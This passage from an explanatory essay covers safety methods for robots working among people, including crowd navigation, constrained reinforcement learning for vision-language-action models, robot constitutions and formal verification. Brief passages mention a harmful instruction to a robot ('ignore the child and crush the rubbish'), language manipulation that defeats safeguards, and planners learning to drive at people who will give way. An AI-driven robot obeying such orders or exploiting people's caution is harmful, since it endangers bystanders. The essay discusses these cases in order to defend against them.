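A new crew, the end of a shift or a fire alarm can change how people move through a corridor, so past forecast errors no longer predict new ones. Adaptive versions of conformal prediction widen the margin after each miss and narrow it when forecasts succeed.

*Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (Li, Guo and Li, 2026) tested how well this works in a simulation of a robot among 20 people. The robot had trained with people who walked at about 1 m/s, but in the test 11 or 12 of the 20 cut across its route at about 1.8 m/s. The margins were meant to contain 90% of people's positions a quarter of a second ahead. With adaptive circles, coverage was 88% after 2.5 s, fell to 52% after 10 s and recovered to 91% after 20 s, by which time the circles were 20 times larger.

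Li and colleagues replaced the circles with ellipses, which stretch in the direction where forecasts go wrong most often. At the 10-second mark, the ellipses still covered only 74% of positions, partly because the software capped the size of the margins. Even with ellipses, the robot collided in 21% of runs, compared with 2% in a familiar crowd. Because the margins widen only after a forecast has failed, they are least reliable just after people change how they move.

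### Why robots freeze in crowds

Large margins around people can keep a robot from reaching its goal in time. In *CoCoNav*, Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot heading into a crowd of eight people walking the other way. A planner that treated adaptive margins as strict limits rarely hit anyone, but most of its runs timed out. A planner that responded only to people's current positions collided in every run.

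Their own method treats the margins as penalties when planning a route, then as limits when checking it. If the route fails the check, the robot looks for a safe way to slow down, turn or stop. If it finds none, it brakes and logs that it had no guarantee at that moment. In crowds of 8 and 12, this robot reached its goal in at least 80% of runs and collided in no more than 10%. But each setting had only ten runs, so 10% is a single collision, and a separate comparison in one of the same crowds gave a collision rate of 20%.

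Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, named this the freezing robot problem. Once the surroundings are complicated enough, the planner judges every way forward unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless detours. (A safety filter can also deadlock in front of a stationary pallet, but for a different reason.)

Trautman and Krause argue that better forecasts would do little to solve the problem. Suppose four workers are walking side by side towards the carrier. Software that perfectly forecasts how each would walk if they ignored the carrier finds no gap between them, but real workers would move closer together to make room. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that the forecast fails because it leaves out the carrier's effect on the people.

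The remedy is to forecast everyone's path together, including the robot's. Trautman and Krause's model can be written as

$$p(f_R,f_1,\ldots,f_n)\ \propto\ \psi(f_R,f_1,\ldots,f_n)\;p(f_R)\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(f_i),$$

where $f_R$ is a possible path for the robot and $f_i$ one for person $i$. Each $p$ is the probability of a path considered alone, and $\psi$ is close to zero when any two paths come too close. The most probable combination is usually one in which everybody, the robot included, moves aside a little.

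*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* reports later experiments in which a robot with a model of cooperation did about as well as people steering it by remote control, at densities near one person per square metre. A planner without the model behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A simpler reactive planner failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

### The danger of expecting people to give way

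A model that assumes people will cooperate can't guarantee safety when they don't. Suppose the carrier and a worker are approaching each other at 1.5 and 1.6 m/s, and the software expects the worker to notice and stop within one second. The worker would cover 1.6 m before stopping and the carrier needs 1.425 m to stop, so a gap of about 3 m looks sufficient. But if the worker is carrying a door, can't see ahead and keeps walking, they collide after 1.1 s, when the carrier has slowed only to 0.6 m/s.

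The planner may also learn to take advantage of people. If its cost function counts only the robot's time and its model predicts that workers will step aside, the fastest route may be to drive straight at them.

Liu and Tomizuka's two-planner design is one way to limit this risk. Their framework allows a forecast of people's movement to depend on what the robot does. The slow planner can use such a forecast to choose a route through the crowd, while the fast controller allows for a worker who doesn't move over. The carrier then sets off towards a gap that is forecast to open, and stops if it doesn't. This will sometimes leave it stuck in a narrow corridor, but the wrong forecast causes a delay instead of an injury.

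### What a robot owes the people around it

No robot can prevent every collision, however cautious its assumptions, because a person can walk into an arm that has already stopped. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes the same problem for a car surrounded by others on a motorway. The car cannot stop one of them from swerving into it, and it could avoid such situations only by staying off the road.

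The three researchers, who worked at the driving-technology company Mobileye, therefore asked what a careful driver owes other people. Their answer, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas. It starts from five rules:

- Don't run into anyone from behind.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Don't insist on your right of way.
- Take care where you can't see far.
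- Avoid any accident you can, as long as you don't cause another.

For the rule about hitting someone from behind, the smallest safe gap is

$$d_{min}=\max\!\left(0,\ v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a_{acc}\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{acc})^2}{2a_{min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2a_{max}}\right).$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, and $\rho$ is the rear vehicle's reaction time. During that time, the rear vehicle may accelerate at up to $a_{acc}$. It then brakes at $a_{min}$ or more, while the front vehicle brakes at $a_{max}$ or less.

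Suppose the carrier follows an identical carrier, both at top speed, so neither can accelerate. If the one in front brakes at 1 m/s², the carrier behind needs a gap of only 0.3 m. It would need 0.86 m if the front vehicle could brake at 2 m/s², and the full 1.425 m if the front vehicle could stop dead. The 1.425 m gap is the right one for following a worker, who can stop almost at once.

Setting $a_{max}$ therefore requires a judgement about what others may reasonably do. A high value covers more situations but slows traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the value, since it determines what a machine may assume about other people.

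*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that nobody collides if everyone follows the rules and the assumptions hold, so after a collision investigators can look for whoever broke a rule. *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (2023) instead learns what share of the effort to avoid a collision each party should make. In one crash it analyses, a driver irresponsibly turned into a road in front of another car, but the paper assigns most of the blame to the other driver, who kept accelerating.

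### Avoiding blame and avoiding harm

Critics object that a machine can avoid blame without avoiding harm. Shashua (2017), in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, calls this a misunderstanding. Under the rules, a car may not hit a car blocking the junction, even if it has a green light, and it may cross a solid line to escape a collision.

That reply answers the charge that the rules let a car use its right of way as an excuse, but it doesn't settle what happens when every option ends in a collision. Shashua says the model forbids a car from avoiding one accident by causing a less severe one, because severity is hard to judge and the software may not know that there is a baby in the other car. In the rulebook simulation described earlier, a similar priority on avoiding blame led to the harder impact.

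How often a vehicle is to blame for crashes is also a poor measure of how many people get hurt. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, the safety engineer Koopman disputes the industry's inference that a vehicle is safe enough if it is usually blameless. Koopman and Widen list several tests, all of which a vehicle should pass, including causing no more harm overall than human drivers and not shifting risk onto vulnerable people.

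Their point about shifting risk applies to a building site. Suppose workers in ear defenders keep stepping backwards into the carrier's path. An investigator might find each time that the carrier kept its rules and the worker should have looked. But after two such accidents a third is foreseeable, and the site manager can slow the carrier down or move its route. The rules for responsibility are useful as a minimum standard for the machine, but the manager also has to count injuries and near misses, whoever was at fault.

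### Keeping a comfortable distance and showing intent

People can dislike a robot's movement even when it is safe. In the 1960s, the anthropologist Edward Hall described zones that people keep around themselves: up to about 0.45 m for intimates, 1.2 m for friends and 3.6 m for more formal dealings. He based these distances on how Americans behave with one another, so they are only a starting point for a robot carrying plasterboard. They also vary between cultures and situations, so they work better as a penalty in the robot's motion planning than as a constraint.

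Workers also need to know where the robot is going. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictability from legibility, which are easy to confuse. A movement is predictable if it matches what people expect when they know the goal, and legible if people who don't know the goal can quickly work it out.

They modelled an observer who expects the robot to move efficiently. When the robot has travelled from its start $S$ to a point $Q$, the observer's probability that it is heading for goal $G$ is

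$$P(G\mid S\to Q)\ \propto\ \frac{\exp\!\big(-C(S\to Q)-V_G(Q)\big)}{\exp\!\big(-V_G(S)\big)}\,P(G),$$

where $C$ is the cost of the path so far and $V_G$ is the lowest possible cost of reaching $G$ from a given point.

Suppose the carrier is going to pull into one of two bays. Both are 4 m ahead, one of them 1 m to the left and the other 1 m to the right. Let each metre of travel carry a penalty of 1, and let both bays seem equally likely at the start. If the carrier drives straight to the right-hand bay, an observer gives that bay a probability of 61% at the halfway point. If the carrier instead moves the full metre to the right during the first half, the path is 11 cm longer, but the probability at that point is 70%.

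*Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2025) combines such concerns in eight principles: safety, comfort, legibility, politeness, social competence, understanding other people, acting early to prevent problems, and suiting the context. The carrier that follows a worker down the whole corridor passes on safety but fails on comfort and politeness, and a test that measured only collisions and delivery times would miss these failures.

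### How people react

Robots that steer around people's likely movements can make shared work faster and more comfortable. In *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lasota and Shah, 2015), people shared a task with a robot arm that either took the shortest path or avoided where they were likely to reach. When the arm avoided those areas, people finished 5.6% faster, kept 15% further from it, and reported feeling safer and more comfortable. Taking the shortest path slowed the team because people and the arm spent more time waiting for each other.

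Showing people what the robot intends may help too. The CMU Robotics Institute reports that shared assembly work became more efficient with a system that predicted people's intentions and displayed the robot's, but its overview gives no figures.

*Enhancing Perceived Safety in Human-Robot Collaborative Construction Using Immersive Virtual Environments* (You, Kim and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which people worked beside a robot in virtual reality. Participants felt safer when the robot had a separate work area. Those who felt safer were also more willing to work with it again.

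A laboratory bench and a virtual site can't reproduce months of working beside a real machine in dust and noise. People can also feel safe when they aren't. A crew that has watched the carrier give way every day for a month may stop looking before stepping into the corridor, even though the carrier still needs 1.425 m to stop.

### Where courtesy and safety pull apart

Li and colleagues simulated people merging into a robot's path from both sides. With their method, the robot collided in 13% of runs, compared with 20% for an earlier method, but it spent 6.1% of its time intruding on people's space, up from 4.3%. They attribute the extra intrusion to their training, which prioritised avoiding collisions over keeping a distance from people.

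In the familiar crowd, an older rule-based method called ORCA intruded least, 1.5% of the time, but collided in 31% of runs. A low intrusion rate therefore can't replace a safety test. It also doesn't show that anyone felt comfortable, because the people were simulated.

The carrier's designers face the same conflict on a smaller scale. Moving to the right early shows workers which bay the carrier is heading for, but it may also take the carrier closer to a doorway where somebody could step out. Giving a worker a generous 1.2 m may leave too little room on the other side. The separation limit should come first, and the carrier can move over early or give extra room as far as the remaining space allows. If there is too little space for either, it can slow down or wait, provided it isn't standing in an escape route.

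## Keeping learned and language-directed robots within the rules

The carrier's route planner produces a list of positions and speeds, which an engineer can check against the rules before the carrier moves. Many newer robots produce no such list because their nominal controller is a learned policy, a neural network that turns sensor readings directly into commands. Engineers train it on examples or by trial and error, without writing down what it will do.

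Vision-language-action models are learned policies that follow instructions in ordinary language, such as "take these boards to the plasterers". *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes the usual stages of training. The model first learns from images and text on the web, including whatever is false or harmful there. It then learns from recordings of robots doing tasks. Some developers add a third stage, which trains the model to favour the runs people prefer.

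### What engineers lose

A safety filter can still check each command from such a model, but an engineer can no longer tell why the robot behaves well. A carrier that slows down at doorways may have learned to recognise either doorways or the yellow frames that all the doorways in its training had.

Small changes in how a robot's surroundings look can make it less safe. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to avoid safety violations, then changed the colours in its simulated rooms. When it picked up objects, it averaged 1.8 violations per run, up from 0.4. They also tested a model trained only for task performance, which averaged 12 violations per run on ordinary search tasks. When given unfamiliar instructions and goals, it almost never succeeded and averaged 72 violations per run, many of them repeated collisions.

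The instruction itself may also be dangerous, because a language-directed robot accepts any sentence, unlike a route planner, which accepts only destinations on its map. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes a recycling robot at a public bin with a child watching it. Someone tells the robot to ignore the child and crush the rubbish with its gripper.

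### Training with a limit on violations

In reinforcement learning, a policy tries actions, receives a reward for progress and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a cost for each violation and a limit on the total. With $\pi$ for the policy, $r$ for the reward, $c$ for the cost and $d$ for the limit, the problem is

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \beta^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \beta^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d .$$

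Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many runs, and $\beta$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later events count for less.

The most common way to solve this uses a Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$, which acts as a price for each violation. Training alternates between two steps. The policy improves its reward minus $\lambda$ times its cost, and then the price changes according to how far the cost is from the limit:

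$$\lambda\ \leftarrow\ \max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\text{cost}-d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of each adjustment.

Suppose the carrier learns how often to squeeze past workers. With $n$ close passes per shift, it makes $40+8n-n^2$ deliveries, because each further close pass saves less time than the one before. The site allows an average of one close pass per shift. At a price of $\lambda$, the best choice is $n=4-\lambda/2$. Starting from a price of zero, with $\eta=1$, training proceeds like this:

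| Price $\lambda$ | Close passes per shift | Deliveries per shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 56 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 53.8 |
| 4.5 | 1.75 | 50.9 |
| 5.25 | 1.375 | 49.1 |
| 6 (after many rounds) | 1 | 47 |

The designer chooses the limit on close passes, which people on the site can discuss, and training finds the penalty. With a fixed penalty, the designer would have had to guess the value of 6. The final penalty also shows that relaxing the limit slightly would gain deliveries at a rate of about six for each extra close pass.

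The adjustments have to be small enough for the penalty to settle. With $\eta=4$, the penalty ends up switching between 4 and 8, and the carrier alternates between two close passes per shift and none. Its average over those rounds meets the limit exactly, but it breaks the limit in half of them.

### An average is not a guarantee

A robot can meet a limit on its average behaviour and still be dangerous in a particular shift. A carrier that made no close passes in 99 shifts and 100 in the next would average one per shift. Hsu and colleagues warn that many dangerous events are rare because they are extreme, so a statistical assessment can overlook them.

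The factor $\beta$ weakens the limit further. When $\beta$ is 0.99, a common value, a violation 500 steps into a run counts less than 1% as much as one at the start, so a carrier could satisfy the formula by avoiding violations only early in the run.

Most of the rules for the carrier are of a different kind. They must hold at every step of every run:

$$c(s_t,a_t)=0\quad\text{for all } t .$$

The two kinds of limit coincide only when $d$ is zero, because costs can't be negative and so an average of zero allows no violations. But training estimates the average from a finite number of runs, so a measured average of zero doesn't prove that the next run will have no violations. Kim calls policies trained with penalties "safety-informed", because the training discourages unsafe actions but leaves them available.

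### How close training gets to zero

Liu's laboratory built a set of simulated tasks to compare such methods. In *GUARD*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested seven constrained methods against one that pursues reward alone, with the cost limit set at zero. In one task, the robot travels to a series of goals among eight hazard areas. It can pass through these areas, but this adds to its cost. The table gives the reward and then the cost per run for four robots and three of the constrained methods. Rewards can be compared only within a row.

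| Robot | Reward only | Lagrange multiplier | Constrained policy optimisation | Learned safety layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple wheel-less "point" | 26.2 / 7.5 | 25.5 / 2.5 | 25.9 / 3.2 | 19.1 / 3.5 |
| Four-legged robot | 59.4 / 8.0 | 35.0 / 2.8 | 60.2 / 8.1 | 24.1 / 46.0 |
| Three-jointed arm | 19.9 / 23.9 | 6.1 / 2.1 | 16.3 / 22.1 | 4.2 / 0.5 |
| Drone | 19.6 / 1.7 | 17.5 / 1.0 | 18.4 / 1.0 | 11.0 / 0.2 |

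None of the seven methods eliminated violations for any of these robots. The multiplier reduced violations for all four, but it also lowered the reward by about 40% for the four-legged robot and about 70% for the arm. Constrained policy optimisation, which restricts each training update so that the predicted cost stays within the limit, kept the reward high but barely reduced violations for the arm and did not reduce them for the four-legged robot.

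The safety layer is a least-change filter that uses a learned linear model of how each action affects the cost. It worked well for the drone and the arm. The four-legged robot moves in a more complicated way that the linear model fits poorly, and there the filter produced nearly six times as many violations as using no safety method.

These results come from small networks and older algorithms, and each figure averages only two training runs. They also include violations during training, each of which could have involved a person on a real site. The point robot trained with a multiplier averaged a safety cost of 0.0034 per step over 6 million steps, or about 20,000 in total.

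Developers therefore let robots make their mistakes in simulation. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a vision-language-action model inside a second model, which predicts what the cameras would see after each action and estimates the risk of collision. Developers can also run a safety filter during training, so that the policy can try only commands the filter accepts.

### Safety training for vision-language-action models

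Zhang and colleagues applied the multiplier method to a vision-language-action model. Their simulated robot had to find an object in a home, pick one up, or do both in sequence. The homes contained many hazards: tight corners, obstacles that drop out of view, fragile objects close together, things balanced on an edge, and dangerous equipment such as a lit stove. Each step in which the robot broke a rule usually added 1 to its cost.

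They compared the result with FLaRe, an existing training method that rewards only task performance, and with a version that also subtracts a fixed penalty for violations. The table gives the success rate and the average cost per run.

| Task | Task reward only | Fixed penalty | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% / 12.4 | 75.0% / 4.8 | 86.5% / 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% / 7.1 | 91.8% / 7.5 | 92.8% / 0.4 |
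| Find and fetch an object | 60.5% / 43.4 | 45.0% / 18.2 | 63.7% / 8.1 |

Compared with training for the task alone, the total penalty for safety violations across the three tasks fell by 83.6%, and the success rate rose by about three percentage points on average. Improving safety did not reduce task success here, presumably because a robot that keeps bumping into furniture also takes longer to find things.

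The model also remained safer when the task went wrong. In the test with unfamiliar instructions and unreachable goals, it averaged 2.2 violations per run instead of 72. It tended to search cautiously for a while and then stop. The traps were essential to this training. A version trained in single rooms without them had nearly three times the cost on the search task and succeeded 64.5% of the time, compared with 86.5%.

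But the limit was generous. Zhang and colleagues set it at 20% of the number of violations FLaRe had settled at. For the fetching task, that is 8.7 (a fifth of 43.4), so a robot could break a rule eight times on every errand and stay within the limit. They also ran the trained policy on a real two-armed robot, which picked up objects and avoided obstacles as it had in simulation. However, they did not measure violation rates in this demonstration, and the robot used separate software to locate objects instead of relying on raw images.

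### Training that depends on whether the robot can still escape

A single penalty for violations applies everywhere, even when there is no danger. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) instead switches between two training objectives. A second network, the critic, learns to estimate the safety score used in reachability analysis, which is negative when the robot can no longer avoid a violation. When the estimate is well above zero, training improves only task performance. Otherwise, it improves only the safety score.

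When the carrier is 0.5 m from a wall and moving at 1.5 m/s, its score with instant brakes is −0.625, so training would push the policy towards braking, regardless of the delivery. At 2 m and 1 m/s, the carrier has 1.5 m to spare, so training would optimise the policy only for the delivery.

The critic needs a danger score for each camera image, but labelling millions of images by hand would take too long. Tayal and Nambi instead use a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to score each one on several points. For a wheeled robot, these are how close the nearest obstacle is, whether the robot is heading towards it, whether they are touching, how much of it is hidden and how much room there is to manoeuvre. They combine these into a danger score with a weighted sum, and calibrate the scale using one yes-or-no label per run that records whether anything unsafe happened.

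They count a run as a success only if the robot reaches its goal without any violation, so their success rates are not comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues. They retested the multiplier method on their own terms:

| Simulated task | Multiplier: clean successes / cost | Switch: clean successes / cost |
|---|---|---|
| Car avoiding obstacles | 22% / 2.7 | 32% / 1.3 |
| Wheeled robot in a cluttered room | 34% / 14.6 | 54% / 6.9 |
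| Finding a place in a home | 59% / 1.8 | 68% / 1.4 |
| Fetching an object | 34% / 9.0 | 49% / 5.5 |
| Arm reaching past a cylinder | 34% / 13.4 | 45% / 3.5 |

The switch seems responsible for much of the improvement. When Tayal and Nambi kept the same critic but used its score as a penalty everywhere, clean successes in the cluttered room fell from 54% to 33%. The new policy also coped better with changes in appearance. New obstacle colours raised the multiplier policy's cost in that room from 14.6 to 22.6, but the new policy's only from 6.9 to 7.8. New colours and new lighting together raised the new policy's cost to 10.7.

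A robot working near people probably still needs a filter when it runs Tayal and Nambi's trained policy, although they present the policy as needing none. In its best task, the robot failed or broke a rule in 32% of runs, and all the tests were in simulation. The critic also needs enough examples of near misses to learn where safe behaviour ends, and these are hard to collect when dangerous events are rare.

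### Harm that geometry misses

All these methods depend on a cost function that somebody has defined, and most of these functions concern contact. A robot arm that carries a full cup of coffee 40 cm above a laptop stays well clear of everything, but a spill would ruin the laptop. The same movement would be harmless with an empty cup, or with a full one above a sink.

Similar cases can arise on the carrier's site. A robot told to leave some boards "out of the way" might stack them against a fire exit because the recess is empty. The stack would be stable and the robot would have hit nobody, but people couldn't get out through the exit.

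Avoiding such harm is called semantic safety, because it depends on what objects and instructions mean. Sermanet and colleagues say it involves many common-sense constraints that are hard to list completely. For example, a robot shouldn't put a soft toy on a hot stove or serve peanuts to somebody with a nut allergy. Whether an action is acceptable can also depend on context. A demolition robot may cut the leg off a table with a chainsaw, but a robot clearing a dining table should not.

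### Robot constitutions

Language models have learned much of this common sense, and a robot can consult one before it acts. Sermanet and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, give the model a constitution, which is a list of rules in ordinary language, and ask it whether an instruction breaks any of them. They also ask it to give a reason, cite the relevant rule and suggest a safer alternative.

They generate the rules from examples instead of starting with broad principles:

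1. A model looks at an ordinary photograph from a home or office and suggests a dangerous addition, such as a chainsaw on the table.
2. An image generator adds it to the picture.
3. The model imagines several situations that fit the picture, writes good and bad instructions for each, and proposes rules that would prevent the bad ones. One such rule is never to point a running chainsaw at a living being.
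4. Software merges thousands of rules into a shorter list and leaves out those that overlap or conflict.

Another process uses a language model to find exceptions to rules. The model invents a case in which following a rule would be wrong, amends the rule to cover it, and repeats this until it finds no more. For example, Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human would forbid life-saving surgery, so the amended version refers to minimising harm. Some exceptions may remain when the search ends, because the model may fail to find them all.

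Sermanet and colleagues argue that rules written by a model are still worth giving to a robot, because the small models it needs for speed may know less than the large ones that wrote the rules. People can also read, dispute and edit a written list. A site manager could add a rule about exits in a minute without retraining anything. Sermanet and colleagues also found a trade-off between very short constitutions, which rely on the model's own good sense, and long, detailed ones, which work better when that sense is faulty.

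Few of these rules would count as specifications, though. One prohibits swinging the robot's arm at high speed near people, without giving a speed or distance. Such rules suit decisions about whether to do something at all, but they need numbers before they can govern a movement.

### The ASIMOV benchmark

Sermanet and colleagues published the ASIMOV benchmark in March 2025 to measure this kind of judgement. It contains nearly 3 million instructions, of which 2,273 are for evaluation. Some go with the altered photographs. Others are based on records from a US database of emergency-room visits, which a model turned into situations such as slicing carrots without the slicer's guard. A third group consists of dilemmas, many from science fiction.

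One small set pairs a picture with instructions such as putting a sheet of paper or a finger under the object shown. Telling which instructions are dangerous requires seeing the picture.

The score is the share of answers that match human judgements of whether an instruction is undesirable. The best combination of model and generated constitution scored 84.3%, higher than models with a human-written constitution or none. Automatic amendment raised one constitution's score from 68.7% to 80.6%.

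So even the best combination disagreed with people on roughly one question in six. Some of those questions have no clear answer, and the set contains far more hazards than an ordinary working day, so a robot would misjudge fewer than one in six of its errands. The models also date from early 2025 and are now several generations old, so newer ones may score higher. Even a higher score would leave a gap, because the benchmark tests whether an instruction is acceptable, not whether the robot carries it out safely. A robot could correctly approve "bring me the coffee" and still carry the cup over a laptop.

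### From a sentence to a limit on movement

To prevent that, the robot has to turn "don't carry liquids over electronics" into something a safety filter can enforce. One way is to let a language model choose the constraint and leave the enforcement to ordinary control software:

1. Cameras identify the objects and their positions, including what the robot is holding.
2. The language model lists the combinations to avoid. For a full cup, it might answer "above the laptop" and "tilted".
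3. Software replaces each phrase with a function of the state that is negative when the robot breaks the rule.
4. The filter corrects any command that would make one of these functions negative.

If the cup is at $(x_c,y_c)$ seen from above, the laptop's centre is at $(x_l,y_l)$ and the cup's tilt is $\theta$, the functions could be

$$h_1=\sqrt{(x_c-x_l)^2+(y_c-y_l)^2}-0.3,\qquad h_2=15^\circ-\theta .$$

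The first constraint keeps the cup at least 0.3 m to the side of the laptop's centre. It doesn't depend on height, so the forbidden region is a column that reaches to the ceiling. If a barrier condition limits the approach speed to $2h_1$ per second, a cup 10 cm from the column may move towards it at no more than 0.2 m/s. Once somebody drinks the coffee, the software can remove both constraints.

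To keep exits clear, the site could forbid the robot to put anything down within 1.5 m of one, and the software would check each place where the robot proposes to put a load. The site's fire plan is a better source of exit locations than a camera, because a half-built exit may not look like an exit.

In this arrangement, the language model never controls the motors, and an engineer can inspect each constraint before the robot moves. But the filter enforces only the constraints it receives. If the laptop is under a sheet of paper and the cameras miss it, the system never creates the column, and the filter correctly lets the cup pass. A model that mistakes too many other objects for electronics is less dangerous, but it can leave the arm no route across the desk. In early 2025, Sermanet and colleagues described the connection between this kind of reasoning and safety-critical controllers as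 still at an early stage.

### Where to put good conduct

Designers can train the policy to behave well, have a reasoning layer examine instructions and plans, or put a filter outside both. The table compares these approaches on hazards a language-directed carrier might meet.

| Situation | Training | Reasoning layer | Outside filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker steps out of a doorway | Helps if training included similar cases | Usually too slow | Stops in time if it has already limited the speed |
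| Boards would block a fire exit | Helps only if blocking exits had a cost | Can catch it, if it recognises the exit | Catches it only if somebody has marked the area |
| Dim light or unfamiliar colours | Behaviour may change | May misread the scene too | Unaffected if it uses a laser scanner |
| Dust weakens the brakes | Helps only if the robot practised on dusty floors | Unlikely to notice | Fails unless somebody lowers its braking figure |
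| Someone gives a harmful order | Unreliable | Its main purpose | Blocks only movements that break its limits |

Training is the only one of the three that improves the robot's own choices. A well-trained carrier slows down early and smoothly, so the filter rarely has to interfere and the carrier is less likely to get stuck. However, nobody can locate the rule in the network or show that the carrier will follow it in a new corridor.

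*VLSA* (2025) argues for enforcing constraints while the robot works, because training alone leaves safety dependent on the model's probabilistic outputs. Its constraint layer can be added to an existing vision-language-action model without retraining. The layer improved the obstacle avoidance rate by 59.16% and task success by 17.25%. The rise in task success is surprising because filters often make robots more hesitant, but it may have come from avoiding collisions, since a robot that knocks something over often fails at its task as well.

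Of these options, only an outside filter can come with a proof, but a neural-network filter has no guarantee. The CMU Robotics Institute acknowledges this limitation in the learned safety indices from Liu's laboratory, which handle more than ten dimensions and allow less cautious movement than hand-designed ones.

The reasoning layer handles cases that nobody has expressed as geometric constraints. It is slow, and the carrier covers 1.5 m every second at top speed, so the layer should finish reasoning before the carrier sets off. Manipulated instructions can defeat safeguards that rely on language. Sermanet and colleagues propose a physically separate "safety brain" that would check every instruction passing between the main model and the robot's body, but they have not built it.

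The certified scanner and the filter should keep control of the carrier's protective stop, whichever model chooses the route. The reasoning layer can refuse an errand or add a constraint, but it should not be able to relax one, because then language input could raise the speed limit. It should also use different cameras and a different underlying model from the policy, so that both are less likely to overlook the same fire exit.

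## Checking the design by proof, testing and monitoring

Before the carrier works among people, somebody has to show that its planner, filter, scanner and brakes together keep them safe. A proof can cover every state, but only in a mathematical model of the carrier. Tests can use the real machine, but they cover only the situations somebody tried. Monitoring covers what happens at the real site, including events nobody thought of, but it provides evidence only after people have been exposed to the risk.

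### Proving that no run breaks a rule

Reachability analysis can find a safe set by working backwards from violations. Engineers also run it forwards to check a finished design. For a carrier braking towards an obstacle, the steps are:

1. Describe the possible starting states. Suppose the software knows the carrier's position to within 5 cm, and its speed is between 1.4 and 1.5 m/s.
2. Describe whatever else is uncertain. Suppose the floor allows braking of 0.9 to 1 m/s².
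3. Compute a set that contains every place where the carrier could come to rest. The shortest stop takes 0.28 + 0.98 = 1.26 m and the longest 0.3 + 1.25 = 1.55 m. Allowing for the position error, the carrier ends up between 1.21 and 1.60 m ahead.
4. Check whether that set touches the obstacle. If the obstacle is 1.7 m ahead, no run of the model can hit it.

This covers infinitely many combinations of speed, position and braking, which no number of test runs could do. For more complicated robots, the software can't compute the set exactly, so it computes a larger one that is sure to contain it. If the larger set doesn't overlap the obstacle, the robot won't hit the obstacle. If there is an overlap, the engineer doesn't yet know whether a collision is possible or the estimate was too rough.

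In this example, the highest speed and the weakest braking always give the longest stop, so checking that one case covers all the others. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) uses the same kind of regularity to replace a check over a continuous range of states with a finite number of checks at extreme points. Steering often lacks this regularity, because turning harder moves the carrier away from one wall and towards another.

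A reachability check also depends on what the engineer leaves out. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a check that compared a factory robot's energy with contact limits for the hands, arms and torso, ranging from 0.49 J for the hands to 1.60 J for the torso. The check treated contact with the head as unlikely because the robot works below 1.2 m, which is under average head height. But a worker who bends down to pick up a dropped screw could put their head in that space.

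### Verifying a neural barrier function

A barrier function must be negative wherever the robot breaks a rule, and wherever it is zero or more, some permitted command must satisfy the barrier condition. An engineer can check both requirements by algebra for the carrier's one-line function, but needs a program to check them for a neural network with thousands of parameters. Testing even a million states would leave the states between them unchecked.

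Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, close those gaps by checking whole regions:

1. The program divides the state space into small regions, which are triangles when there are two state variables.
2. In each region, it works through the network layer by layer and encloses every curve between two straight lines. This gives upper and lower bounds on the network's output and on its derivatives, which determine how fast the output changes as the robot moves.
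3. It encloses the robot's equations of motion in the same way and combines the results into a lower bound on the barrier condition. Because the bound is a straight-line formula, its lowest value is at a corner of the region, so the program needs to check only the corners.
4. If the lower bound is zero or more, the whole region passes. If the opposite bound proves a violation, the function fails. Otherwise, the program splits the region in two and tries again.

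Splitting works because a short piece of a curve is nearly straight. The carrier's braking distance at speed $v$ is $v^2/2$. Two parallel lines enclosing that curve must be at least 0.28 m apart between 0 and 1.5 m/s, but can be as little as 5 mm apart between 1.0 and 1.2 m/s.

Vertovec and colleagues completely verified six networks on an ordinary desktop computer. One took 1.7 s, compared with more than ten minutes for an older general-purpose solver. The hardest took 36 minutes and used about 3 million regions. Their largest system, a cart that balances a pole, has four state variables. A simplified model of the carrier and one worker needs only three, but the full model needs eight.

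For larger systems, researchers often check a sample of states instead. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (Bhave and Khound, 2026) describes a barrier function trained for a simulated drone with 12 state variables. Near the edge of the safe set, 99.98% of the sampled states met the barrier condition. The paper calls this kind of result a statistical estimate, not a proof.

An average over samples can also hide poor performance in particular conditions. An earlier version of the function scored 99.97% overall but only 69.6% when the drone was hovering without rotating. The final version scored 99.1% in that condition.

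The final version then made 1,152 simulated flights from rest without a collision, but some flights entered the 0.4 m margin around the obstacles by up to 0.25 m. The barrier condition assumes continuous control, whereas the drone's computer changed its command only every 0.05 s. Backup checks and emergency braking, which nobody had verified, took over in 2% to 13% of control steps. Without them, 5 of 576 flights hit an obstacle, so the drone's safety depended partly on unverified parts of the design.

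### Making the model match the machine

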